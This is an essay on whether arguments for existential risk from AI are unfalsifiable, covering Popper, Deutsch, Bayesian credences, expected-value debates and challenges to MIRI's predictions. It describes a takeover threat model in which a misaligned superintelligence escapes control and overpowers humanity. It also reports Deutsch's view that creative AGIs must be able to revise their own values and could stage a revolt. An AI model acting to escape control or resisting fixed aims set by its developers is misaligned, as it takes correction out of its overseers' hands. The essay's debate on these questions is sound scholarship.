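# Are arguments for existential risk from AI unfalsifiable?

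## The objection and its roots in Popper and Deutsch

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and some of their critics reply that the argument is unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made this idea famous, and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, extended Popper's ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Many who raise the objection today draw on both, including Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of the podcast Increments. Their opponents come mostly from the rationalist community, which grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI, and from effective altruism, a movement whose members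 try to work out how to do the most good.

The objection is that no possible observation before a catastrophe would count against the claim that AI will or could cause one. On this view, the claim gives no knowledge of the future, and nobody should act as though it did.

The argument under attack became widely known through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has three steps:

1. People can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Brains are physical systems, and no known law of physics makes human ability the ceiling.
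2. The developers may fail to give it the aims they intend. They shape an AI by rewarding its behaviour, and several different sets of aims can produce the same behaviour in training. The result would be misalignment, an AI's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Greater intelligence would not cure this, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal that its makers would hate.
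3. A misaligned superintelligence could overpower humanity. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so it would have a reason to escape control and the ability to succeed.

Each step of the argument contains a "can", a "may" or a "could". People who accept it disagree about how much stronger the wording should be, and this matters because only some wordings are falsifiable.

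### What would contradict the claim

In *Science*, a lecture on his own early work, Popper (1957) traced the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and Sigmund Freud explained it by repression and sublimation. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Both theories could explain both men, and Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory failed to fit. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should seem to shift slightly away from it, and photographs from the eclipse of 1919 might have shown no shift. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when the theory could have failed. The matching complaint about AI risk is that a disobedient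 AI confirms the theory, while an obedient one doesn't count against it because it may be hiding its aims.

Whether an observation could refute a statement depends on the statement's logical form. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper pointed out that one white raven would refute "all ravens are black", though no number of black ravens could prove it. "There are white ravens" can be proved by finding one but can't be refuted, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. Popper classed statements of this second kind, taken in isolation, as non-empirical.

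"Superintelligence could kill everyone" is like the claim that white ravens exist. A century of good service from a superintelligence would not refute it, just as another black raven would not refute the claim about white ravens. Only a general theory on which the catastrophe is impossible would contradict it, so the objectors are right about the logic of this wording. But their point applies only to existential statements taken in isolation. Popper pointed out that an existential statement can add to the testable content of a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom and so told them what to look for. The possibility of an AI catastrophe could become testable in the same way, as part of a theory of how trained systems acquire aims, provided that the theory has consequences people can check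 in weaker systems.

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a universal conditional, so one superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. That makes it falsifiable by Popper's standard, which requires only a conceivable observation that conflicts with the claim. The test does not have to be cheap or safe, and this one would be neither. If the claim is true, the test would kill everyone, including the researchers, so the only result they could record is that the claim is false.

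A prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone also needs a time limit to be falsifiable. Popper observed in a footnote that nobody can falsify a statement of the form "for every x there is a y" if the y may turn up arbitrarily late, but that limiting the delay can make such a statement testable. "Every superintelligence will kill everyone at some time or other" is therefore unfalsifiable, but adding "within ten years of its completion" makes it falsifiable. A date does the same for a plain forecast. "AI will kill everyone before 2040" would be falsified if people were still alive in 2040.

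Many people instead state their view as a probability. A person's p(doom) is their credence, or degree of belief, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Neither catastrophe nor survival would strictly contradict a p(doom) of 10%.

Popper knew of this difficulty, which threatened his account of physics because physics is full of probabilities. If a coin is fair, the probability of twenty heads in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Because that is not zero, the run does not contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and neither does any longer run. Popper conceded that this seemed fatal to his ideas about method. He answered it with a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as a series of accidents. If experimenters can repeatedly produce a large deviation from the predicted frequency, they should treat the probability estimate as falsified, even though logic alone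 does not require it.

The rule gives little help with the 10%. Nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence, and neither a 10% event nor a 90% event is improbable enough for anyone to treat it as ruled out. For single events Popper offered a definition:

αPk(β) = αF(β)

The probability that an event k, taken as a member of the sequence α, has the property β equals the relative frequency of β in α. "The chance of a five on the next throw is 1/6" is then shorthand for a statement about throws of fair dice in general. The probability can change with the sequence. A man's chance of dying within a given period may differ depending on whether he is counted among people of his age or people of his occupation. Popper did not mind if others read such a number as a degree of rational belief, as long as it was based on a frequency, because only the frequency is testable.

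The frequency view needs a sequence of similar events, and it is hard to see what that would be for an AI catastrophe. Counting past inventions would give a very different number from counting past encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. By 1959 Popper had moved some way from the frequency view and thought that single events might have real propensities towards particular outcomes. A follower of the later Popper can therefore accept that there is a chance of catastrophe and still ask how anyone could find out that it is 10% and not 1%.

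### What Popper used falsifiability for

Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to separate the statements of empirical science from other meaningful statements. The logical positivists, a school of philosophers active in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a sentence nobody could verify had no meaning. Popper rejected this, partly because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, verifiability would admit "unicorns exist" as a scientific statement. He complained that readers kept mistaking falsifiability for a rival test of meaning, and he called it "a sheer myth" that he had ever proposed it as one.

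Popper did not intend falsifiability as a test of truth either. He remarked that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. He thought that nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths, and credited Empedocles with a forerunner of the theory of evolution. In the 1959 edition he added that he had once failed to see that some irrefutable doctrines are still open to rational criticism. He later gave the example of the claim that there is a Latin formula which cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can refute this claim, because it is impossible to try every formula in every manner. But what people know about disease counts against it, so it is reasonable to think it false. If background knowledge can count against an unfalsifiable claim, it can presumably also count in favour of one.

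So the inference "unfalsifiable, therefore not knowledge" needs another premise, most obviously that only falsifiable claims can be knowledge. Popper did not believe that, and by its own standard the premise cannot be knowledge, since no observation would contradict it. He presented his own criterion as a proposal for a convention, to be judged by how fruitful it proved. He did hold the narrower view that empirical evidence cannot support an untestable theory in the scientific sense. This is a fair complaint against anyone who offers a p(doom) as a scientific result, but it does not apply to someone who offers the three steps as an argument and invites others to find the faulty one.

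### The argument against historicism

Popper's argument against historicism provides a better premise. Historicism was his name for the belief that people can scientifically predict the long-run course of human history, and he had mainly Marxism in mind. Masrani quotes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, the last of four essays against longtermism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or in its strong form matter most, in deciding what to do now.

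Popper's first premise is that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. His second is that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He inferred that nobody can predict the future course of history, so there can be no science of history modelled on theoretical physics, and the historicists' project fails. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Popper found convincing in itself because a person who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He gave a formal proof in *The Open Universe* and, as Masrani notes, credited the technique to Alan Turing.

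Popper himself applied the conclusion to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. It still allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. For example, an economist can predict that shortages and price controls, without effective punishment, will produce a black market. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, centuries ahead, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of human society.

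Claims about AI fall on both sides of this line. "Superintelligence will arrive in the 2030s" forecasts an invention, so Popper's argument applies to it. But the argument only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, and a person can reasonably expect researchers to find a vaccine without knowing its formula. "A superintelligence with the wrong aims would overpower its makers" is conditional, like the claim about the black market, though economists have observed black markets and no one has observed a superintelligence. The AI claim counts as the kind of scientific prediction Popper permits only if a tested theory supports it.

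Popper's argument also applies to optimists. Whether researchers will learn in time how to give a superintelligence the aims they intend depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, so the argument undermines confident forecasts of success as well as of failure. Taken alone, it does not change the possibility of catastrophe.

### Deutsch on prophecy, explanation and AI

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch turned this into a general distinction between predictions, which are conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and prophecies, which are claims to know things that depend on knowledge not yet created. People in 1900 who tried to foresee the twentieth century could not have given nuclear power or the internet any probability, because they had no conception of either.

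Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. One could replace the goddess, the grief or the underworld and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is the tilt of the earth's axis, and replacing the tilt would leave the opposite seasons of the two hemispheres unexplained. Deutsch does not think testability is enough, because a prophet's claim that the sun will go out next Tuesday is testable but gives nobody a reason to take it seriously. His standard is stricter than falsifiability in that it rejects some testable theories, but more lenient in that an explanation can be hard to vary before anyone has tested it.

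This supplies the premise the objection lacked, that a claim about the future is knowledge only if it follows from a good explanation. The argument has changed some people's minds. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by a writer who for about a decade thought AI was the greatest threat to humanity. Deutsch persuaded the writer that the arguments' fault lay in their underlying philosophy of "knowledge, prediction, and personhood".

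Deutsch's views on AI go well beyond the theory of knowledge. In a 2022 interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, he called himself a follower of Popper, described thinking as speculation and criticism, and said that no computer program at the time could do it. He said much more about AI in a late 2023 podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

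Deutsch accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as creatively as a person, must be possible, because a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can, including a brain. For the same reason, he held that nothing can surpass an AGI in kind. This does not refute the third step of the risk argument, which needs only a large advantage in speed or knowledge. Two machines capable of the same computations can differ enormously in both. Deutsch had a partial answer. An AI improving its own hardware would have to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks, so he found runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the story.

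Pinker asked why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave, given that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. Deutsch replied that a creative system cannot be obedient. Nobody in 1900 could have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would provide a way to make plentiful electricity, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have found it. He thought that a creative mind must likewise be able to change its values or it will run into a dead end. In his view, AGIs would therefore be people with rights, and making them work for humans would be slavery. He told Walker that if there is an AGI catastrophe at all, the most plausible kind is a slave revolt. He guessed that people would avoid the mistake of enslaving AGIs, and recommended bringing them into society much as parents and teachers bring in children. An interviewer in Audible's *David Deutsch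 on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* summarizes him as expecting AGIs to pose no greater risk than humans do.

Deutsch's position grants much of the risk argument. If creative systems must be free to revise their values, developers cannot fix an AGI's aims in advance, which is a stronger claim than the argument's second step makes. Deutsch disagrees with the argument about what such a system would be and how it would come to behave decently.

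He also compared research on AGI safety to research on the safety of starships, because nobody yet knew what technology either would use, and said that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, a judgement based on the systems of 2023. The comparison also raises a problem for his own claim that "AGIs will be people", which concerns a technology that, on his account, nobody yet knows how to build. He can reply that this claim is a prediction rather than a prophecy because it follows from an explanation, the universality of computation. The other side can say the same of the three steps in its argument. The dispute is then about whose explanation is harder to vary, rather than whether anyone may make claims about future AI.

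### The Bayesian alternative

Most rationalists and effective altruists do not begin from falsification at all. They hold that a reasonable person has credences of varying strength and revises them as evidence comes in. The rule for revising them is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The credence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E equals the earlier credence in H, multiplied by the probability of E if H is true and divided by the overall probability of E. The rule is easier to use with odds. The new odds on H are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Someone with a credence of 10% in H has odds of 1 to 9. An observation that is twice as probable if H is true as if H is false moves the odds to 2 to 9, a credence of about 18%.

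Falsification is an extreme case in this scheme. If H rules E out, the likelihood ratio is zero, and one observation of E brings the credence in H to zero. Popper's complaint about Adler also holds. If the drowning and the rescue are each as probable whether or not Adler was right, the ratio is 1 in both cases, and neither story should change anyone's credence in his theory. The scheme differs from strict falsification in counting evidence that makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less credible without contradicting it.

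Popper rejected this as an account of science. He denied that induction exists and insisted that surviving severe tests does not make a theory probable. Deutsch's objection to Walker's question about p(doom) was more practical. He argued that a person who answers zero or one breaks the Bayesians' own rules, because no evidence could then change the answer. A person who gives any other number, even one in a million, will hear that this is far too high for the end of civilisation and that any sacrifice is justified to prevent it. He added that the whole discussion has been about the contents of someone's head. His complaint about sacrifice concerns how people weigh outcomes, and one can accept Bayes' rule without accepting that any sacrifice is justified.

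Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs, within limits, as "cognitive hygiene". Forecasters who do this and adjust their numbers have outperformed pundits with big ideas. To estimate the chance of a terrorist attack, for example, they may start from the number of attacks in recent years and adjust up or down. Pinker acknowledged that when people are spectacularly ignorant, they may in effect be picking numbers at random.

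Bayes' rule does not help with that, because it governs how credences change and does not determine where they should start. There is also no count of past AI catastrophes on which to base a starting credence. Suppose one person starts at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2, and both see evidence that is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. If both apply the rule correctly, they end up at about 1% and 91%.

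## 2020–2024: Chugg and Masrani on prophecy, probability and action

Chugg and Masrani would reject both of those starting numbers. In December 2020 each published an essay criticizing a working paper in which the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in judging an action one can often ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. AI was only one of their examples. Chugg had come to the subject through effective altruism and still admired most of the movement, but he thought it had escaped emotional and religious authority only to submit to "mathematical authority".

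### The expected-value example

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that 10^15 people are still to come. They got there by giving civilisation a 1% chance of lasting the billion years or so until the earth becomes uninhabitable, with 10 billion people in each century. They then supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000:

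10^15 × 10^−5 = 10^10 lives per $1 billion

A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Masrani (2020) compared this with the paper's figure for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out bed nets. At about $3,500 per life, the same gift there saves about three people.

Chugg complained that nobody can lose an argument of this kind, because whoever makes it can answer doubts about one number with a bigger number elsewhere. He compared it to an astrologer's promise that "struggle is in our future". The table varies the two main inputs. The 10^45 comes from a later draft of the paper, where it is the figure for the most populous of six scenarios, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way. Chugg offered the credence beside it as an absurdly small one.

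| People counted | Cut in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 10^15 | 0.00001% | 1,000 |
| 8 billion (those now alive) | 0.001% | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.00001% | 0.008 |
| 10^45 | 10^−19% | 10^19 |

Chugg wrote that AI safety would still be more than twice as effective as bed nets even at the credence in the second row. This understates his point, since 1,000 lives is about 350 times as many as three.

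Researchers have measured the cost of saving a life with a bed net by running trials and counting deaths, and there are data on the number of people alive today. But no data constrain the 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years, or the 0.001%. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe falling after a grant, so nobody can find out that the true figure was a hundred times smaller. Masrani concluded that the argument is unfalsifiable because anyone using it can adjust its inputs without limit. He added that one could even use it to defund work on existential risk, by inventing "super x-risks" with still larger stakes.

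They are right about the inputs, but the same freedom to choose them can produce the opposite result. The third row keeps the paper's own estimate of what the money can do but counts only living people, and bed nets become the better buy. A Bayesian also doesn't have to favor whichever option has the largest estimate. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a later essay that shares its title with Masrani's but accepts Bayesian reasoning, compares the longtermist donor with an investor who thinks he has spotted a bargain. Few people beat the market, so the investor should start with a strong presumption that he is mistaken. So should a donor who finds an opportunity thousands of times better than the best known charities. By the essay's calculation, without such a presumption, an expected future population of 10^24 would make it worth spending the entire GDP of the United States to reduce existential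 risk by five chances in a quadrillion.

Masrani objected more radically that the future has no expected value at all. One can extend any list of possible futures by adding one in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on without end. He pictured an infinite row of alternating black and white balls, half of which seem to be black. Because the supply is infinite, one can rearrange them to put two black balls before each white one, and then two thirds seem to be black. Since the proportion depends on the arrangement, Masrani held that the probability of drawing a black ball is meaningless without a measure, a rule that fixes how much weight each part of the infinite set gets. He saw no such rule for futures.

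This shows only that counting can't produce a probability here, not that there can be none. If the first ball has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total is 1 however the balls are shuffled. Masrani can fairly ask where these probabilities come from, but that repeats his complaint about missing data and doesn't depend on infinity. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of the number of guests at his Christmas party. The evening could go in infinitely many ways, but a host can still make a decent estimate.

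### Laws, trends and "if it is built"

Daniel also replied to Masrani's use of Popper's argument against historicism. He was happy to give up a theoretical history modelled on physics, but asked why longtermists could not make do with the conditional predictions Popper allowed.

Daniel's test case was climate policy. What the year 2100 will be like depends on progress in batteries, nuclear fusion and carbon capture, the kind of progress Popper said nobody can foresee, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the climate. Nobody had observed human-level AI or six degrees of global warming, but people had seen smaller versions of the trouble in both cases. AI systems, for example, had already pursued badly specified rewards and failed in conditions unlike those of their training. Daniel granted that the discussion of climate was significantly better grounded, but thought the two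 problems differ "in degree but not in kind".

Masrani answered in 2021 that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour. Trends stop, so a parent who extrapolated a baby's growth would wrongly expect a fifty-foot adult. Daniel had mentioned Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a way to estimate when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable, but despite its name it is a trend. Masrani also blamed the extrapolation of trends for *The Population Bomb*'s false forecast of mass famines in the 1970s. He called "we will have AGI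 in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction.

The distinction works against anyone who reads an arrival date for superintelligence off a graph. It works less well against Daniel, whose sentence about Moore's law began with an "if". Masrani's own appendix also blurs it. Drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, he called climate predictions for eighty or a hundred years ahead basically meaningless, and defended only the findings that the greenhouse effect exists and that temperatures will rise as greenhouse gases accumulate. The second finding is conditional, and future emissions depend on trends and inventions, as AI does. Climate science has better support than the argument about AI because scientists have tested the link between greenhouse gases and temperature.

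Masrani asked what laws could support longtermist predictions in the same way, a question that is hard to answer for AI. Popper's exception covers a claim of the form "if anyone builds it, then ..." only if a well-tested theory supports the claim and the outcome does not depend on what people learn in the meantime. "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will escape control" fails the second condition, because researchers might learn how to control one before anybody builds it. Adding "with today's methods and today's understanding" fixes this, but the claim then does not apply to a system built after a breakthrough. Even with that addition, the claim did not qualify in 2021, because nobody had a well-tested theory of what aims a highly capable system would get from its training.

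### Why they refuse to give a p(doom)

In November 2024 Chugg and Masrani debated Liron Shapira, a software engineer who had accepted Yudkowsky's case about AI since 2007 and hosted a podcast on the subject. In the episode, Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024), they discussed the theory of knowledge and left superintelligence for a second debate.

Shapira opened by asking for their p(doom). Chugg said any number he gave would swing wildly from day to day, and he would neither defend it nor bet on it. Masrani said he objects on principle to putting numbers on his beliefs. If asked simply what he believed, he said, he would put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. But he had not read all of Yudkowsky and was willing to hear the argument from the beginning. He did worry about autonomous weapons and face recognition.

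Shapira then asked about human extinction from any cause. Chugg wanted to take the causes one at a time, because astronomers have counted asteroids and can explain how often they come near the earth, while nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. He and Masrani both objected to *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which as they recalled puts the risk from AI at one in ten and the total risk this century at one in six. A figure for volcanoes comes from the geological record, and Masrani thought that putting it beside the figure for AI meant using the word "probability" for two different things. He didn't mind people rating the strength of their beliefs on a ten-point scale, as long as they didn't call the result a probability.

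Chugg imagined Shapira putting the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and the political scientist John Mearsheimer putting it at one in fifty. They would ask each other why and soon be arguing about weapons and incentives. Chugg said that this conversation is the useful part and that a new probability at the end adds nothing.

Shapira tried to elicit beliefs about risk without asking for a probability. He asked whether the next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one, and Masrani said solid. Asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, Masrani replied, "Not in that circumstance, no." Shapira also imagined the three of them discussing the risk of nuclear annihilation behind closed doors and coming out to call it "too close for comfort", which he suggested would mean something like 1% to 20%. He admitted that he couldn't say whether the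 chance of nuclear war in the next century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times the chance of a large asteroid impact.

This comparison is awkward for Chugg and Masrani because they accept a numerical probability for an asteroid impact. If that probability is about one in a million per century, anyone who thinks nuclear war is clearly more likely has already put its probability above one in a million. Further comparisons can narrow the estimate, such as whether a war would be more or less surprising than drawing the only red ball from a bag of a hundred. Most people would end up with a wide range that shifted with the news. This supports Chugg's complaint about precision, but a wide range still has a meaning.

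Shapira explained his own numbers partly through betting. Before the 2024 presidential election, a new poll might move his estimate by one percentage point, which changed the odds at which he would bet but not which candidate he thought would win. One can also check whether someone's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, over many forecasts. Linch, a commenter on Chugg's 2020 essay, had proposed this as the way to choose between rival credences. Chugg replied that he would rather judge the arguments directly than trust anyone's past luck. Linch conceded that calibration means little for very small probabilities, perhaps anything below one in a thousand, but was suspicious of people who claimed accuracy at one in ten billion without having shown it at one in ten.

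Neither test can be applied to extinction itself, because nobody could collect on a winning bet and the event can happen only once. A good record on elections and wars is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but much less so on a subject where the forecaster has never had feedback.

When Chugg asked Shapira what ideal his numbers were supposed to approximate, Shapira named Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence so far and initially gives shorter programs more weight. It would supply the starting credences that Bayes' rule leaves open, but no computer can carry it out. Shapira compared it to the first idea for a chess program, searching every possible line of play, which would have taken longer than the lifetime of the universe but was a step towards programs that win. The analogy is imperfect because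 chess programmers could test their shortcuts against the results of games, whereas no one can compare a p(doom) of 10% with what Solomonoff induction would have given.

The debate also turned to what Popper called the content of a theory, which is how much information it gives about the world. "It will rain on Monday and on Tuesday" gives more information than "it will rain on Monday", and can't be more probable. Popper inferred that science does not aim at high probability, since the most probable statements give almost no information. Chugg gave the example of an engineer who designs a satellite using general relativity, although physicists know that the theory is wrong about very small things. A Bayesian can agree with all of this, because people can value a theory for its content and still want to know how far to rely on it.

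Popper's point does expose a tension in the case for AI risk. "AI will somehow end in disaster" is more probable than any particular story of how, but it is also much harder to refute. Adding a mechanism, a sequence of events and a date would make the claim easier to test but less probable. An advocate who stays vague to keep p(doom) high therefore makes the claim harder to test.

### Acting before a test

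People who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide what to do. Linch complained that people who call the future too uncertain for numbers then act as though their unspoken intuitions were good enough. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves about 286,000 people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same money spent on AI safety does as much good if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0036 percentage points. A donor who simply wants to save as many living people as possible, and who chooses nets, is in effect betting that the true reduction is smaller. A donor may also choose nets because, as *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* argues, a charity that can see whether its work succeeds can improve it, while a speculative project may keep failing without anyone noticing.

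Chugg made this idea central to his answer to Linch. He argued that people should stop looking for the optimal decision because every decision has unintended harmful consequences. Better painkillers led to an opioid epidemic, and cars led to car accidents. He thought the most important thing was a society in which people can criticise past decisions and correct them. He also thought that attention is limited, so guessing at the problems of distant centuries takes time away from problems that people can learn from now.

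People can correct a mistake only if they survive it, so a society can repair the harm done by a painkiller but not its own extinction. Chugg wrote that the best we can do is to safeguard our ability to make progress and correct our mistakes, and someone who believes AI is dangerous could adopt the same principle. It still gives some reason to doubt particular remedies, since a treaty or a ban can also be a mistake, and some are hard to undo.

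In practice, Chugg accepts that a good argument can justify precautions against a catastrophe even when nobody has tested or measured the risk. His 2020 essay kept nuclear war and pandemics among the causes worth working on, because those problems exist whatever one assumes about future generations. In 2024 he said that probability is no use for thinking about nuclear war, but that one can still prepare for it. He rejects the case for worrying about superintelligence because he finds the arguments for it poor, not merely because it is untestable.

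People often compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that one should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice, however small the chance of getting it. The last row of the table works in the same way. The usual answer is that a risk of several percent is much too large to compare with Pascal's case, and that people insure their houses against much smaller risks. If the risk is 10%, $1 billion that reduced it by a thousandth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That is nearly three times as many as the nets would save.

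*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* reports a disagreement on this. Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias hold that the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, while Eli Lifland argues that the work is not much more effective than the best ordinary charity if future generations aren't counted. The arithmetic could support either view, depending on how much of the risk the money removes. The answer to the charge of Pascal's wager also assumes the 10% figure, so it gives Masrani, who compares AI doom to the Rapture, no reason to accept that figure.

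Chugg is right that astronomers can now estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, but they can do so because they surveyed the sky. Before those surveys, anyone deciding whether to pay for the telescopes had to rely on an argument about a risk nobody had measured. The same reasoning supports paying for research into how AI systems acquire their aims, which costs little and might show that the fear is misplaced. It gives much less support to stopping AI development, because that would mean giving up a great deal even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

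## 2023–2024: What should a theory of AI catastrophe predict beforehand?

Research into how AI systems acquire their aims can help settle whether the danger is real only if people say beforehand what researchers should find if it is. In 2023 and 2024, several people who took AI risk seriously complained that the most pessimistic theorists had not made such predictions. These critics reasoned with credences and Bayes' rule rather than starting from Popper, and argued that the case for near-certain doom fell short by that standard too.

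### Barnett's challenge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024 (MIRI, 2024). It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, because it believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity. MIRI was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, since it thought that nobody could really demonstrate the most worrying ones until it was too late.

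Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, replied in a comment on the post. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at under 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused. As he summarized their argument, a single AI with long-term aims of its own improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its aims bear almost no relation to the ones its developers tried to instil, so it kills everyone. Barnett thought that anyone whose model of the world supports such confidence in such sweeping claims should also be able to "make novel predictions about the state of the world prior to AI doom". He knew of no major prediction MIRI had made in twenty years that had come true. He began with a low credence in doom because new technologies had mostly turned out well, and he had seen little to raise it.

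Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to confident predictions of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who described his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, asked whether the same complaint applied to him. Barnett said it did not, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%, so Barnett was not calling every pessimist's view unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later renewed the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

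An earlier critic on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, had a different objection to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes many ways superintelligence could arise and many ways it could end in disaster, and the critic compared refuting them to cutting heads off a hydra. One reply was that the list is finite, so a sceptic can refute the scenarios one at a time. For example, if three independent scenarios each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. If researchers rule one out, the chance falls to 19%.

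That works if the pessimist's credence falls. If it stays at 27% because the pessimist has just added a fourth route to catastrophe, the critic is right about the hydra. A pessimist can guard against this by listing the routes in advance and reserving some probability for those nobody has thought of. Sceptics also have a quicker option than ruling out scenarios one by one. Most of the scenarios assume that developers may fail to give an AI the aims they intend, so evidence that training reliably instils the intended aims would make all of those scenarios less likely at once.

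### When the end is easier to predict than the path

Barnett expected the reply that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps along the way. He attributed this view to Yudkowsky and called it a cop-out, because forecasts usually get worse further into the future. Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Their example is the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. They conclude that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

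Barnett's rule has exceptions, because endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to them. But in each of the usual examples, the forecaster knows something that determines the endpoint regardless of those steps.

A forecaster who predicts that Stockfish will win knows that it has repeatedly beaten strong players, that the rules define winning, and that its programmers built it to win. Barnett asked what corresponds to this for AI. Would humanity and the AI be playing a game that only one side can win? Would all the humans be on one side and all the AIs on the other? Would the AI aim to win, and would winning mean killing everyone or only ending up with more resources? The chess example supports the third step of the risk argument, that a far more capable opponent gets its way, but not the second, because Stockfish's goal is already known. Predicting extinction requires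 some reason to think that a superintelligence would have aims incompatible with human survival.

One commenter gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1/2^60, less than one in a billion billion. Physicists know the half-life because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms, and they can predict that about half of any large sample will decay in the first minute. An AI catastrophe could in principle work the same way, although nobody has measured a yearly risk for it. A steady risk of 1% a year would add up to about 63% over a century, even if nobody could predict the year.

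The same commenter pointed out that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without being able to forecast the weather two months from now. Barnett answered that a climate forecast is about averages, while a weather forecast is about a particular day. Extinction is a single event, so it is more like the weather. Another commenter added that people who forecast the climate of 2100 almost always forecast it for 2040 and 2070 too, and that it would be suspicious if they didn't.

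That commenter's other example was an asteroid. An astronomer who expects one to hit the earth can use its orbit to say where telescopes will see it beforehand, though perhaps not what colour it is, which has nothing to do with why it will hit. Asking pessimists for this kind of prediction is more reasonable than asking them to predict everything about the coming years. Someone who expects superintelligence to be misaligned does not have to know which company will build it or when. But if their reason is that training gives AI systems unintended aims, they should be able to say what that process will do in weaker systems. MIRI partly conceded this in its own post, where it welcomed other people's demonstrations of "intermediate or precursor capabilities".

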